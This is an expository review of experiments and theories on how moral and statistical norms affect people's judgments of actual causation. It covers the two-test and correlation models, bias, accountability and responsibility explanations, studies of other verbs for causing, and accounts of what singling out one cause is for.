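| Breaks it | Keeps the rule | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Keeps the rule | Breaks it | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Breaks it | Breaks it | 0.91 | 0.30 |

In the correlation model, Sam's causal strength rises by about 0.25 if he breaks the rule when Brook has kept it, and by about 0.20 if he breaks it when Brook has too. Gill and colleagues found the reverse. They note that the model can produce their result with other probabilities, for example if people are less likely to imagine Sam's permitted act than Brook's. A defender of the model would need some reason to think people's imagination differs in this way.

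Evidence from frequencies seems to favour the correlation model instead. Gill and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Morris and colleagues, in which participants learned how likely each event was from pictures of urns containing balls of different colours. The ratings showed abnormal inflation and supersession, but not the extra effect when both events were abnormal. That effect was still missing when they looked only at the cases with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, where the two-test model predicts it should be largest. The correlation model predicts only a small effect in those cases, which is closer to what Morris and colleagues observed.

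Gill and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. The effect may occur with rules but not with frequencies, or people who see explicit probabilities may treat the task as a mathematical puzzle and stop relying on intuition. A study using a story that describes frequencies without numbers could help decide between these explanations, but it would need a very large sample. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting even the effect with moral rules takes about 2,400 people, and frequency has a much weaker influence in such stories.

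The dice game from *Causal superseding* gives another comparison, because its probabilities are known exactly (1/2 for the coin, and 35/36 or 1/36 for the dice). Applying the two formulas to the coin flip gives these values next to the ratings that Kominsky and colleagues collected:

| Rule of the game | Dice roll | Average rating of the coin | Strength by the two tests | Strength by correlation |
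|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Likely | 5.19 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Both needed | Unlikely | 2.88 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Either enough | Likely | 4.27 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Either enough | Unlikely | 4.46 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Neither model fits all four ratings. The two-test model correctly predicts that the dice make no difference when either factor is enough, whereas the correlation model predicts a huge change. The predicted change would be smaller if people mostly imagined possibilities close to what really happened, since the dice roll succeeded in every version. But the two-test model gives the coin almost the same strength in the last three rows, while people rated it much lower in the second row than in the last two. The correlation model fits that difference better. Only 107 people were spread across the four versions, so these differences should not be given too much weight.

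### Someone who never touched the bottle

Both models assume that people judge a cause partly by imagining things that did not happen. Alternatively, norm violations may simply draw attention to whoever committed them. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by varying how normal an event was when it had no effect on the outcome (*Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*).

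In the first story, Mike accidentally knocks a bottle in a crowded bar. Jack reaches out to catch it, but Peter pushes him, and the bottle falls and spills. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, yet people usually rate the person in Mike's position as more of a cause. Some philosophers and psychologists have concluded that people in such cases think about physical force rather than what would have happened otherwise.

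The researchers changed only how easily Jack could have caught the bottle. In one version he is a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach, and in the other he is slow and the bottle is hard to reach. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 626 participants rated Mike 0.69 and Peter 0.60 on average when Jack was likely to catch the bottle, and Mike 0.80 and Peter 0.53 when he was unlikely to. Jack never touched the bottle in either version, so physical force alone doesn't obviously explain the change. But if people imagine what would have happened without Peter's push, it matters whether Jack would have made the catch.

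A second experiment, with 2,086 people and five new stories, sometimes reversed the usual preference. In one story, paperwork makes James tired in the afternoon, and a barista secretly gives him decaffeinated coffee instead of the regular coffee that could have prevented this. Across the five stories, when the thing that could have prevented the outcome was normal, such as a daily cup of coffee, people rated the person who interfered with it 0.82 on average and the original source of the problem 0.67. When it was unusual, the averages were 0.71 and 0.73. The results varied a good deal between stories, and the shift was weak in one.

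O'Neill and colleagues found that both counterfactual models could fit these judgments, though the correlation model fit slightly better. The close fit is weak evidence by itself, since each model in the first experiment had four adjustable probabilities to match four averages. The change in ratings is stronger evidence because the researchers predicted it before collecting the data. It supports the idea that people imagine alternatives, but doesn't show what calculation they perform on those alternatives.

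### Cases where normality seems not to matter

Preemption is harder for the two-test model, although it does give the right answer about Suzy, whose rock shattered the bottle before Billy's could. The necessity test holds fixed everything not on the path from her throw to the bottle, including the fact that Billy's rock never hit it. Without her throw, the bottle then stays whole, so necessity is 1. Sufficiency is also 1, because her throw is enough to break the bottle. The causal strength of her throw is therefore 1 − P(C) + P(C), which is 1 whatever P(C) is.

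Icard and Knobe's measure conflicts with how people ordinarily judge Billy's throw. They note that the measure can never be zero for an event that occurred along with the outcome, since such an event always has some sufficiency. Billy did throw, and a throw from him is enough to break the bottle, so his strength is at least P(C), his probability of throwing. If he throws rocks every day, that could be 0.9, yet people would ordinarily say he played no part in breaking the bottle.

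The evidence on this point is thin. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with simulated collisions was unpublished when Woodward wrote, and it covered only frequencies. For rules, such as whether Billy had permission to throw, Woodward relies on his own sense of what people would say. Henne and colleagues claim that the two-test model can account for judgments about preemption. In one of their experiments, a bet pays out if either of two players scores a three-point basket. One scores early in the game and the other near the end, and people say that the early basket won the bet. Woodward doubts that normality has anything to do with this. Once the first basket had won the bet, the second could make no difference, however often either player scores.

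The simplest fix is to add a step before sampling in which people use causal structure to discard events that played no part. Halpern and Hitchcock's theory already has such a step. Their definition counts the backup assassin's readiness as a cause of death only if he actually put poison in the drink, a condition that does not involve normality. The ranking of worlds then applies only to the remaining candidates.

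Morris and colleagues, whom Woodward quotes, prefer to treat the judgment as a single process that gives every factor a score. When a camper drops a match, the colour of his shirt scores zero, the oxygen scores a little and the match scores a lot. Billy's throw also scores zero, which is difficult to explain if a factor's score depends on how normal it is. Unlike the shirt's colour, which could never have started the fire, Billy's rock could easily have broken the bottle.

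The wording of the question also matters. Some experiments ask how likely a cause would be to produce its effect if no other cause were present. Woodward points out that answers to this question do not depend on how common the cause is, and that there is good reason to want such an answer. A poison that kills half of those who swallow it is just as dangerous in a town where people swallow it often, and how often others swallow it has no bearing on whether it killed a particular person.

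## Do norms shape causal judgment itself, or only blame?

The models of imagined alternatives assume that someone who agrees that Professor Smith caused the problem is making a judgment about causation, although the person may only mean that the professor is to blame. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) begins with a story in which the two are hard to tell apart. Mark is rollerblading along a footpath behind Lauren when a cat jumps out of a bush. Lauren steps aside into his path, and they collide. In an earlier study by the same researchers, most people who read this story named the cat as the cause. When the story added a rule against rollerblading on the footpath, most named Mark.

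The collision happens the same way in both versions, but people's answers change. Psychologists and philosophers have offered four explanations, which differ on whether people who name Mark are making a causal judgment at all and, if they are, whether it is a mistake.

### Four explanations

The psychologist Alicke holds that the answers reflect a bias. He thinks people see causation as a matter of fact, but when someone has behaved badly, they want to blame him and exaggerate his part in the harm to justify it. In a 1992 experiment that Güver and Kneer describe, a speeding driver collides with another car. Some participants read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from them. People rated the driver as more of a cause of the accident when he was hiding cocaine.

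Samland and Waldmann, in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, defend an accountability view. "Did Mark cause the accident?" can be a question about what happened or about who should be held accountable. If people think it is about accountability, their answers depend on norms even though their causal reasoning does not. They have understood the question differently from how the researchers meant it, but they have not made a mistake.

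On the responsibility view of Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, saying in ordinary English that Mark caused the accident is already close to saying "Mark is responsible for the accident". People who name him because he broke the rule are therefore using the word correctly, not confusing two meanings of it. In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose apply this view to theories of actual causation that philosophers test against what ordinary people say. They use Knobe's version of the shared-computer story, in which the computer crashes. A theory based on causal structure alone implies that both employees caused the crash. Theories that add normality come closer to people's answers, but Livengood and colleagues report that these also fail on some versions of the story. They recommend dropping what is typical from such theories and keeping only rules about what people ought to do.

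The fourth explanation is the counterfactual view, which underlies the models of imagined alternatives. On this view, norms affect the causal judgment itself, and blame may follow from that judgment.

The bias and responsibility views are the hardest to separate, because both connect causal ratings with moral ones. Sytsma repeated Alicke's experiment and found that people also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving. Poor driving ability is a good reason to hold someone responsible for a crash, so the responsibility view can explain the result. But Sytsma accepts that, on this view, someone's gender or general character should not affect causal ratings unless it leads people to infer something relevant. The bias view predicts that anything that makes a person look bad can raise their causal rating.

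The four views make different predictions about how three kinds of norm violation should affect causal ratings:

| View | Someone breaks a pointless rule | Someone breaks a rule without knowing it | A part of a machine malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Rating rises | Little or no rise | No rise |
| Accountability | Rating rises if people hold the person accountable | Little or no rise | No rise |
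| Responsibility | No rise | Little or no rise | No rise, unless a part can be "responsible" |
| Counterfactual | No rise | Rating rises, unless ignorance makes the act seem normal | Rating rises |

### Which question are people answering?

Someone who breaks a rule by accident or unknowingly has an excuse, so Samland and Waldmann varied what the rule-breaker knew and intended. They concluded that accountability explained the causal ratings better than blame or counterfactual reasoning did. According to Güver and Kneer's summary, Kirfel and Phillips later found that people who break a rule unknowingly get no higher causal ratings than people who keep it.

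The accountability view predicts this result, but the result doesn't rule out the other views. Ignorance also reduces blame and responsibility. Kirfel and Phillips themselves prefer a counterfactual explanation, in which people don't see an unknowing violation as abnormal and so don't imagine the person acting differently. That is possible, but unless someone separately measures how abnormal the act seems, the explanation looks like an adjustment made to fit the result.

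If the question is the problem, a task that makes its causal meaning clearer should remove the effect. *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*, an earlier paper by the same two defenders of the accountability view, reports that norms no longer influenced causal judgments when participants learned the causal information one trial at a time. Danks, Rose and Machery (2014), in *Demoralizing Causation*, also report types of causal thinking that moral considerations do not affect. These results show that people can learn what depends on what without moral interference, but they are less informative about causal selection. Someone who watches a long series of cases is likely to think about how well a factor produces its effect in general, which a rule has no bearing on, while readers of the pen story have to say which of two people caused a single shortage.

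Kirfel and Lagnado (2018), in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, looked at the role of knowledge in a story with no rule to break. On Friday, Tom and Ben park at the same time in the two central spaces of a town's market place, and a delivery truck can't park. In the conjunctive version the truck needs only one space, so both cars are needed to block it. Tom has parked there every day that week, while Ben has either done the same or not parked there until Friday. In some versions they learn from a sign that a truck may need the spaces on Fridays, but the sign doesn't forbid parking.

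The 453 participants rated how much each man had caused the outcome, from 0 to 10. In the conjunctive version with the sign, Ben's average rating was 6.07 and Tom's was 4.86 when Ben parked there only on Friday. Without the sign, their ratings did not reliably differ. The abnormal inflation that researchers had attributed to frequency therefore appeared only when the men could have known about the truck.

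Neither the two-test model nor the correlation model includes what the agents know, so both have trouble explaining this result. A blame theorist has a simple explanation. With the sign in place, Ben looks inconsiderate because he avoids the market place all week and then parks there on the one day he has been warned about. Kirfel and Lagnado's second experiment, with 735 people, fits this reading. There the truck could come on any day, about once every nine days or once every four weeks, so parking on a Friday was no worse than parking on a Tuesday, and how often Ben parked no longer made a difference. Kirfel and Lagnado attribute the change to the outcome having become a matter of chance. Their design can't separate the two explanations, because the outcome became a matter of chance at the same time as Friday parking stopped being worse.

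But blame does not explain everything in the first experiment. When the truck needed both spaces, so that either car was enough to block it, the frequent parker, Tom, received an average rating of 6.66 and Ben 6.16. If people were only blaming Ben for choosing the wrong day, he should have been rated higher here too. The counterfactual models predict this reversal, though it was small, and among participants who saw the sign it fell just short of statistical significance.

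### Tools and broken parts

When someone uses a tool to do something immoral, people rate the user as more of a cause than they otherwise would, but they don't rate the tool any higher. This seemed to support the blame explanations, because nobody holds a tool accountable. If norms worked through imagined alternatives, one might expect both ratings to rise, since the harm would not have happened without either the user or the tool.

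Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral professors and malfunctioning tools*, reply that this expectation misunderstands the counterfactual view, in which causal judgments depend on the alternatives people consider relevant. When a user does something wrong, the obvious alternative is that he behaves properly. The tool has done what it was made to do, so people have little reason to imagine it doing anything else. On this account, the user's rating should rise and the tool's should not, which is what earlier researchers had found.

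The reply also predicts that a tool should get a higher causal rating when the tool itself departs from a norm. In Kominsky and Phillips's last experiment, malfunctions affected the causal ratings of artefacts much as immoral acts affected those of people. Ratings rose similarly in Gill and colleagues' experiment with misplaced wires.

A desire to blame is a poor explanation for these results, because people feel no need to punish a wire. The results also count against the accountability view as a complete explanation, because a wire can't be asked to justify itself. A defender of the responsibility view could answer that people call a faulty wire "responsible" for a fire, but Sytsma describes judgments of responsibility as broadly moral, and a wire isn't responsible in that sense.

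Someone who favours the blame explanation can still say that judgments about objects and judgments about people come from separate processes. Güver and Kneer limit their own claims to people who break prescriptive norms. The two-process view is consistent, but its defenders have to treat it as a coincidence that supersession follows the same pattern for broken prohibitions and unlikely dice rolls. The evidence leaves room for blame to contribute to judgments about people, since it could account for some of the gap that Icard and colleagues found between immoral and merely unusual acts.

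### Rules that have nothing to do with the harm

The strongest evidence for bias comes from five experiments by Güver and Kneer, with 2,688 participants after exclusions. In one story, based on a real disaster, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. It touches Mark's cigarette and ignites, injuring several people.

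In one version, no rule is mentioned. In the others, Mark breaks one of these rules:

- The festival forbids smoking.
- The festival forbids people to go topless, and Mark comes in his underwear.
- The organisers have asked everyone to wear a green cap, to set a world record. Mark agrees but then goes without one, and the attempt fails.

Only the smoking rule is related to the fire. The dress code is a sensible rule about something else, and the cap rule has no serious purpose. Each of the 195 participants read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Mark caused the injuries. All three violations raised this rating. Participants did not think he had known about or wanted the injuries, whichever version they read.

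A second group of 287 people read the version with no rule and one of the other versions on the same page, which was meant to make them notice that the rule was the only difference. Güver and Kneer then repeated both designs with a story in which sparks from building work set fire to rubbish bags that Mark has left outside his block of flats. In the versions with a rule, Mark breaks a city regulation against leaving things near the entrance, a city regulation requiring blue bags (his are grey), or a building rule that tenants must tie their bags with a sailor's knot. The table shows how much each violation raised Mark's causal rating in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

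| Story and design | Relevant rule | Unrelated rule | Pointless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival, one version each | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Festival, side by side | 0.70 | 0.09 | about 0 |
| Rubbish bags, one version each | 1.85 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Rubbish bags, side by side | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The two designs use slightly different measures of effect size, so it is easier to compare how many people gave Mark the same causal rating in both versions. When the rule was pointless, more than 80% did so in the festival story and 78% in the story about the bags. When the rule was relevant, about a third did so in the festival story and 42% in the story about the bags. Seeing two versions on one page may encourage people to match their answers to be consistent, but that can't be the whole explanation, because most people still gave different answers when the rule was relevant.

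Güver and Kneer also tested whether people thought a man who ignores rules should have seen the accident coming, which would be a proper reason to hold him responsible. In two experiments, with 960 and 680 people, half the participants judged how foreseeable injuries were before learning that anyone had been hurt. The unrelated and pointless rules made no reliable difference to this judgment, but they still raised Mark's causal rating once people knew the outcome. Participants who judged foreseeability after learning the outcome thought the rule-breaker could have foreseen more, which Güver and Kneer attribute to hindsight.

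These results are a serious problem for the responsibility view, whose defenders say that the forbidden act must be connected to the outcome. The defenders could instead say that ordinary people hold someone responsible for a fire because he wore no cap, but most people stop doing so once they see the two cases together, so by their own standards the judgment was a mistake. The bias view explains this well. Mark broke his word and spoiled the record attempt, and people who disapprove of that may let their disapproval affect how they judge his part in the fire.

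In the combined data from the two stories, the effect of the rules on causal ratings disappeared when Güver and Kneer controlled for how much people blamed Mark. We would expect this if blame drives causal ratings, but also if people blamed Mark more because they saw him as more of a cause. A correlation between the two ratings does not show which came first.

This case is a problem for the counterfactual view because the powder would still have caught fire if Mark had worn the cap. The rule makes it abnormal for him to go without the cap, but not to smoke. Güver and Kneer still call their evidence against this view preliminary, because they never asked participants whether the injuries would have been less likely if Mark had obeyed the rule.

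The counterfactual view can explain at least one of these stories in another way. Mark is at a shooting range, and a hiker frightened by a wild boar tumbles down a hill into the path of his bullet. The unrelated rule forbids anyone to use the range without protective gloves and glasses, and Mark wears neither. The rule therefore forbids him to shoot, and if he had obeyed it by going home, he would not have hit the hiker. This reading doesn't work for the cap or the knot, where obeying the rule would clearly have changed nothing. The counterfactual view needs something like blame to explain those cases.

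The bias view has the opposite difficulty, because the effect of relevant rules remained substantial even though it shrank when people compared the versions, and most participants judged on reflection that the rule mattered. Güver and Kneer point out that some biases persist. People still choose differently when options are described in terms of "lives saved" rather than "lives lost", even after being shown that their choices are inconsistent. But those two descriptions are of the same options, whereas it is disputed whether the smoking ban makes a relevant difference to what Mark caused, so this comparison can't settle the question.

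### Other words for causing

Nearly all of these experiments use the word "cause", though people usually describe causing things in other words. Schwenkler and Sievers note in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm* that "cause" is only the 135th most common verb in a large collection of English, and that about 40 of the top 100 verbs can describe particular ways of causing things, such as "put", "cut" and "kill". They also cite research suggesting that people most often use "cause" to assign responsibility for something bad. If so, experiments with this verb may reveal more about responsibility than about causal thinking in general.

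Schwenkler and Sievers compared "cause" with other verbs in three written stories. One was a version of the pen story. In another, Mr Smith borrows his wife's car, and she is late for an appointment because she can't find her keys. In the third, Alex and Benni each inject the same mouse. One is supposed to inject poison and the other an antidote, but the second secretly injects poison too, and the double dose kills the mouse. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

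| Statement | Person broke a rule | Person kept to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Smith caused the problem | 5.32 | 3.70 |
| Professor Smith took a pen | 5.82 | 5.97 |
| Mr Smith caused his wife to be late | 6.14 | 2.64 |
| Mr Smith made his wife late | 6.11 | 3.44 |
| Mr Smith put the keys in the drawer | 6.81 | 6.68 |
| Alex caused the mouse to die | 5.83 | 3.58 |
| Alex killed the mouse | 5.80 | 3.65 |
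| Alex injected the mouse with the poison | 5.56 | 6.00 |

The effect extends to "made" and "killed" but not to "took", "put" or "injected". Schwenkler and Sievers conclude that norms influence a causal statement only when people use it to hold someone responsible. The key story exaggerates the contrast, because in the version where Mr Smith follows the rules, he has also told his wife where the keys will be. The two versions therefore differ in what she knew and how much of the delay was due to her, as well as in whether he broke a rule.

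The counterfactual view can also explain why norms have no effect on judgments with some verbs, as Schwenkler and Sievers partly acknowledge. Whether the professor took a pen does not depend on what the assistant did, so people have only one candidate cause and norms cannot affect which one they select.

They designed a fourth experiment to meet this objection. In an animation, a circle and a square take turns jumping onto a box, each when a light turns green for it. Each time one lands, a triangle on a neighbouring box flies into the air. At the end both jump at once, and the triangle goes higher than usual, falls and shatters. In one version, the light is green only for the circle, so the square jumps out of turn. The researchers excluded nearly half of their participants for failing a comprehension check. The remaining 163 completed sentences with "square", "circle" or "circle and the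 square".

When the square jumped out of turn, 38.9% of participants said that it alone caused the triangle to break, and 31.9% said that it alone broke the triangle. When both shapes had a green light, each figure was 1.1%. The share who said that the square alone "bounced the triangle into the air" was 15.3% when it jumped out of turn and 7.7% when both had a green light, a difference that could be due to chance. Schwenkler and Sievers argue that the bounce depended on both shapes, just as the breaking did, so only the moral tone of the verb can explain the contrast.

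But in every earlier round, one shape had been enough to bounce the triangle. The triangle broke only when both shapes jumped. So the breaking had a conjunctive structure, while the bounce had a disjunctive one, at least to someone who had watched the earlier rounds. The two-test model predicts that jumping out of turn will raise the square's rating for the breaking but not for the bounce. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would need to use a neutral verb to describe an outcome that clearly requires both shapes.

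Schwenkler and Sievers also quote Hart and Honoré's objection to the view that saying someone "caused" a harm is really a way of judging him responsible for it. We often give the fact that someone caused a harm as a reason for holding him responsible, and it could not be a reason if "he caused it" already meant "he is responsible for it". The objection is weaker against the view that "cause" has both a factual use and one that implies responsibility, since the factual use could supply the reason.

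### Is causation itself normative?

Some philosophers go further than any of the four explanations. They argue that if people's judgments of actual causation depend on norms, then so does actual causation itself, so whether one event caused another depends partly on which norms apply. In *Norms in Actual Causation*, McDonald thinks this inference is hasty, even if the ordinary concept of causation involves norms.

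One argument that causation itself depends on norms is that a theory of causation should agree with people's judgments about particular cases. McDonald replies that the theory should also respect people's general beliefs about causation, including the belief that it would exist in much the same form if humans had never evolved. A relation that depended on human rules, such as rules about office pens, would not exist in much the same form without humans.

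McDonald's alternative, causal relativism, holds that one event causes another relative to a set of alternative possibilities. The professor's act caused the shortage relative to a situation in which he leaves his pen and the assistant still takes hers, and the assistant's act caused it relative to one in which she leaves hers and he still takes his. Both relations hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Norms only lead people to consider the first comparison and ignore the second.

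Hitchcock makes the other argument. He asks why people would need a concept of actual causation if they already knew the causal structure. On his account, they need it to pursue their goals within the norms that limit what they may do. McDonald replies that people might have the concept because of the way they learn, whether or not it serves a special purpose. In experiments that Michotte published in 1946, one shape moves up to another and stops, and the second moves off. People see the first shape launch the second, unless there is a gap between the shapes or a long enough delay. They can see this in a single observation, whereas a norm applies to a type of act or object. McDonald proposes that children begin with a concept based on such cues and learn only later to take norms into account, while the concept continues to refer to the same relation.

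Young infants do respond to such cues, but the claim about how the concept develops is still a proposal. McDonald concedes that norms might affect which cues stand out even early on, and that this would need testing. The argument from relativism is stronger because it shows that the experiments are compatible with causation being independent of norms. It treats both the professor and the assistant as causes, each relative to a different comparison, and only people's interests favour one comparison over the other.

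### Would it be a mistake to lose the effect?

The answer matters to courts because the US Supreme Court, in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), told them to rely on the common understanding of causation. Güver and Kneer warn that jurors who do so may exaggerate a defendant's causal role because he broke a rule unrelated to the harm. Their participants were all Americans recruited online who read one of three stories, so it is uncertain how far this applies to jurors who have heard a whole trial and deliberated together.

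The same question arises for a reasoner with a mechanistic world model, which would not single out the professor. If Alicke is right, this reasoner avoids an error that most people make. On the accountability view, it can answer the factual question as well as anyone but would need moral or legal rules to decide who is accountable. If Sytsma and his colleagues are right, it lacks the ordinary concept of a cause. Its own concept might be better for science, but it would misunderstand an ordinary speaker who said that the professor caused the problem.

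The experiments support different verdicts for different kinds of norm. Raising Mark's rating because he wore no cap looks like a mistake, since most people don't do it when they can compare the cases. By the same test, it doesn't look like a mistake to raise his rating because he smoked where smoking was forbidden. Malfunctioning parts also get higher ratings, though nobody blames them, so blame can't be the only reason norms affect the ratings. At least part of the effect seems to come from how people choose among causes. To decide whether a reasoner would be worse off without the effect, we need to know what that choice does for people.

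## Why would people single out one cause at all?

Someone who knows the whole causal structure of a situation can already predict what will happen, work out what an intervention would change, and say how things could have gone differently. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe ask what more anyone could want from a causal concept. People still single out one factor as the cause, so unless the habit is pointless, it must have some further use.

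Hitchcock and Knobe give the example of a student who gets an F on a test and wonders how she could have avoided it. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the Earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All of this may be true, but only the thought about drinking helps her do better next time. They propose that causal selection separates useful thoughts like this one from the rest. Causal structure includes every factor people could change to alter the outcome, and selection picks out the ones they should change.

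Abnormal factors are often good to change, for reasons that differ with the kind of norm. Suppose a reviewer rejects a philosophy paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. A different reviewer or a paper with hardly any "and"s would have prevented the rejection, but writing that way would help only with this one reviewer. In the pen story, making the assistant go without a pen would have solved the receptionist's problem, but it would have inconvenienced someone who had done nothing wrong and left the professor breaking the rule. In the factory, Jane could have oiled the machine, but she would have had to check with Lauren each time and might have neglected her own work.

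The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. In another of their stories, an intern needs two signatures before he can give a patient a drug. The pharmacist confirms that it is in stock, and the attending doctor approves it although hospital policy forbids this use. The patient recovers. The 3,422 participants agreed more strongly that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (an average of 3.9 on a seven-point scale) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5). A hospital that wanted more such recoveries would need to encourage the doctors, since the pharmacists already sign.

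Hitchcock and Knobe claim that people's habit of singling out one cause is worth having because it tends to lead them to good interventions, even if it sometimes misses the best one. They don't claim that "cause" means "the best thing to change", or that the habit arose because it was useful.

The best place to intervene depends on what people want. Hitchcock and Knobe mention a proposal by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi to treat as the cause of a harm whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If the assistant had a drawer full of pens and the professor had none, the assistant would be the cause under Calabresi's test. A reasoner with perfect causal knowledge and any goals at all would still have to decide where to intervene, but it could compare the options directly, without first calling one factor the cause. It could not work out from its causal knowledge alone whether to care more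 about the rule or the expense.

### Three purposes compared

Woodward compares this purpose with two others. In his version of the intervention account, people think about future situations in which they don't know what will be present. Someone who wants to start a fire can usually count on dry leaves but not on a lit match, so they need to supply the match. Someone who wants to prevent a fire can remove either. Intervening on the match is therefore better for starting a fire and no worse for preventing one.

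The reasoning reverses when either factor is enough on its own. Suppose two diseases are both fatal, and one is much more common. Preventing the common one will save more lives, while someone who wanted to cause a death could use either. So the common disease is at least as good a target for both goals.

Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg work this out in *Inference From Explanation* for two balls that must each get past a blocker to hit a third ball and send it through a gate. Ball A gets past 20% of the time and ball B 80% of the time. For each ball, the table shows how much the chance of the outcome changes between ensuring that the ball gets past and ensuring that it is blocked.

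| Structure | Intervening on ball A | Intervening on ball B |
|---|---|---|
| Both balls needed | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| Either ball enough | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

In each row, the ball that people tend to select has the larger number. Woodward notes that a real choice of intervention would depend on more than frequency. Lightning and matches are both rare causes of fire, but lightning is much harder to produce. He suggests testing whether this difference affects which cause people select.

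The attribution account, which Woodward credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng, starts instead from the problem of guessing an unknown cause. For example, a patient has symptoms that either of two diseases could have produced, and the doctor doesn't know which one is present. The sensible guess is the more common disease. If people select causes in the same way, they will favour the normal cause whenever either cause would have been enough to produce the effect.

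When the outcome requires both factors, people have no single source to guess. Woodward suggests that they may then think about why the outcome is usually absent. A forest may have no fire because there is no match or because there are no dry leaves, and a missing match is the more common reason. People who attribute the absence of fire to the absence of a match may then attribute the fire to the match.

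But participants in these experiments know that both causes were present, so they have nothing to guess. Woodward replies that the intervention account is similarly odd, because it also has people answer a question about one occasion by thinking about others. Someone who has just seen a fire, though, has a reason to think about the next one but no comparable reason to pretend not to know what started this one. People might pretend out of habit, since they often have to guess in daily life. A reasoner with perfect causal knowledge never has to guess, so it would have no use for attribution in this sense.

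The remaining candidate is the balance of necessity and sufficiency that the two-test model calculates. It is reasonable to want a cause to be both necessary and sufficient for its effect, but Pearl's measure also combines the two, with the weights reversed, and Woodward asks why the two-test model's version should fit people's judgments better. He suggests that the other two purposes may explain this, because in simple cases the two-test model favours the same factor as someone choosing an intervention or guessing a source would. If so, the balance is a convenient method and not a purpose of its own. A perfectly informed reasoner could report necessity and sufficiency separately, and would have no reason to combine them unless someone needed a single number for some purpose.

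### Where they disagree

When two factors both occurred, all three purposes point to the same one. Woodward argues that they also point to the same cause in an experiment by Quillien and Lucas with three urns. A player draws one ball from each urn and wins if at least two are coloured. One ball in 20 is coloured in the first urn, 10 in 20 in the second and 19 in 20 in the third. When the player draws three coloured balls, people give the draw from the second urn the highest rating as a cause.

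Woodward gets this answer by finding the most likely winning pair, which is the second and third urns, and then choosing the less likely draw of the two. The two-test model needs this procedure because its formula, applied to each urn directly, scores the third urn above the second, 0.50 to 0.48. The intervention account doesn't need it, because fixing the second draw changes the chance of winning by 0.905, while fixing either of the others changes it by 0.5.

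In another version, the third urn gives a black ball and the player wins with the first two. People rate the first urn highest, but the second would still be the best one to control in the next game, because the urns haven't changed. To match people's answer, the intervention account has to hold the black ball fixed. Woodward does this by setting the third draw aside, since a black ball did not help the player win. This is sensible, but it means people's judgments depend on what happened in this game as well as on what would be useful in the next.

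A result from Gerstenberg and Icard's experiment with colliding balls is harder to explain. When two balls both had to get past their blockers for a third to go through the gate, and neither did, people had to choose which blocked ball explained why the third stayed out. Either block was enough to keep it out, so the two-test model favours the block that usually happens, as would an account based on prevention or on guessing the most likely source. But people chose each block half the time. Woodward points out that this makes sense if people want to bring about the same outcome again, because either block would do. But with that goal, they should also have been indifferent when both balls got through and either was enough, and they were not. The intervention account can fit both results, but it can't predict either unless we know in advance which goal people will have.

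The purposes diverge more when one factor can combine with many others. Malnutrition may not kill anyone by itself, but it can make many infections fatal. Suppose half of a population is malnourished, and each of ten infections independently strikes one person in ten and kills only the malnourished. About 33% of the population then dies. Eliminating one infection would reduce this to 31%, and eliminating malnutrition would reduce it to zero. Yet if a malnourished person dies with a single infection, the two-test model gives the infection a strength of 0.95 and malnutrition 0.83.

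When a malnourished person dies of an infection, Woodward expects a coroner to record the infection as the cause, while a public health researcher might name malnutrition. He knew of no experiment testing which cause people select, but he thinks there is a good case for selecting malnutrition. So if the purpose of selection is to find good interventions, people can select the wrong cause even when they follow their usual criteria.

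### What a listener learns

People also name causes to inform someone else. Suppose your flatmate Suzy had to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You remember that she was good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which was which. She tells you that she got in because she passed anatomy. You would probably conclude that anatomy was her weak subject, though she didn't say so.

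Kirfel and colleagues tested this kind of inference with videos of the balls and blockers and with an animated version of the motion-detector story. In the first experiment, 154 people first chose an explanation themselves. When the outcome required both events, 89% named the abnormal one, compared with 32% when either was enough. They then saw a scene that showed whether both events were needed but not which one was abnormal, and learned which event a man called Ben had named as the cause. Their ratings of whether Ben's event was the abnormal one, from 0 (definitely normal) to 100 (definitely abnormal), averaged 85 when both events were needed and 41 when either was enough.

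The second experiment, with 143 people, hid the causal structure instead. Participants knew which event was abnormal and had to work out whether the outcome had required both events. On a scale from 0 (either was enough) to 100 (both were needed), they averaged 74 when Ben had named the abnormal event and 27 when he had named the normal one. Their answers were similar whether the abnormal event was rare or against the rules.

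Kirfel and colleagues compare these answers with calculated probabilities. In the second experiment, 87% of participants had themselves named the abnormal event when both events were needed, and 33% had when either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand, the chance that both events were needed, given that Ben named the abnormal one, is 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or about 0.73, which is very close to the average answer of 74. If he named the normal one, the chance is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275, apparently by subtracting their first result from 1, which makes the fit look closer than it is. When Ben named the normal event, participants correctly inferred that either event was more likely to have been enough, but they were less confident than the calculation justifies.

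These experiments show that people can recover unstated facts from a named cause, at least when they have just chosen explanations themselves and have only two possibilities to consider. They don't show why speakers favour an abnormal cause over a normal one when the outcome needed both. As Kirfel and colleagues point out, listeners could learn just as much if everyone followed the opposite pattern, as long as everyone knew that pattern.

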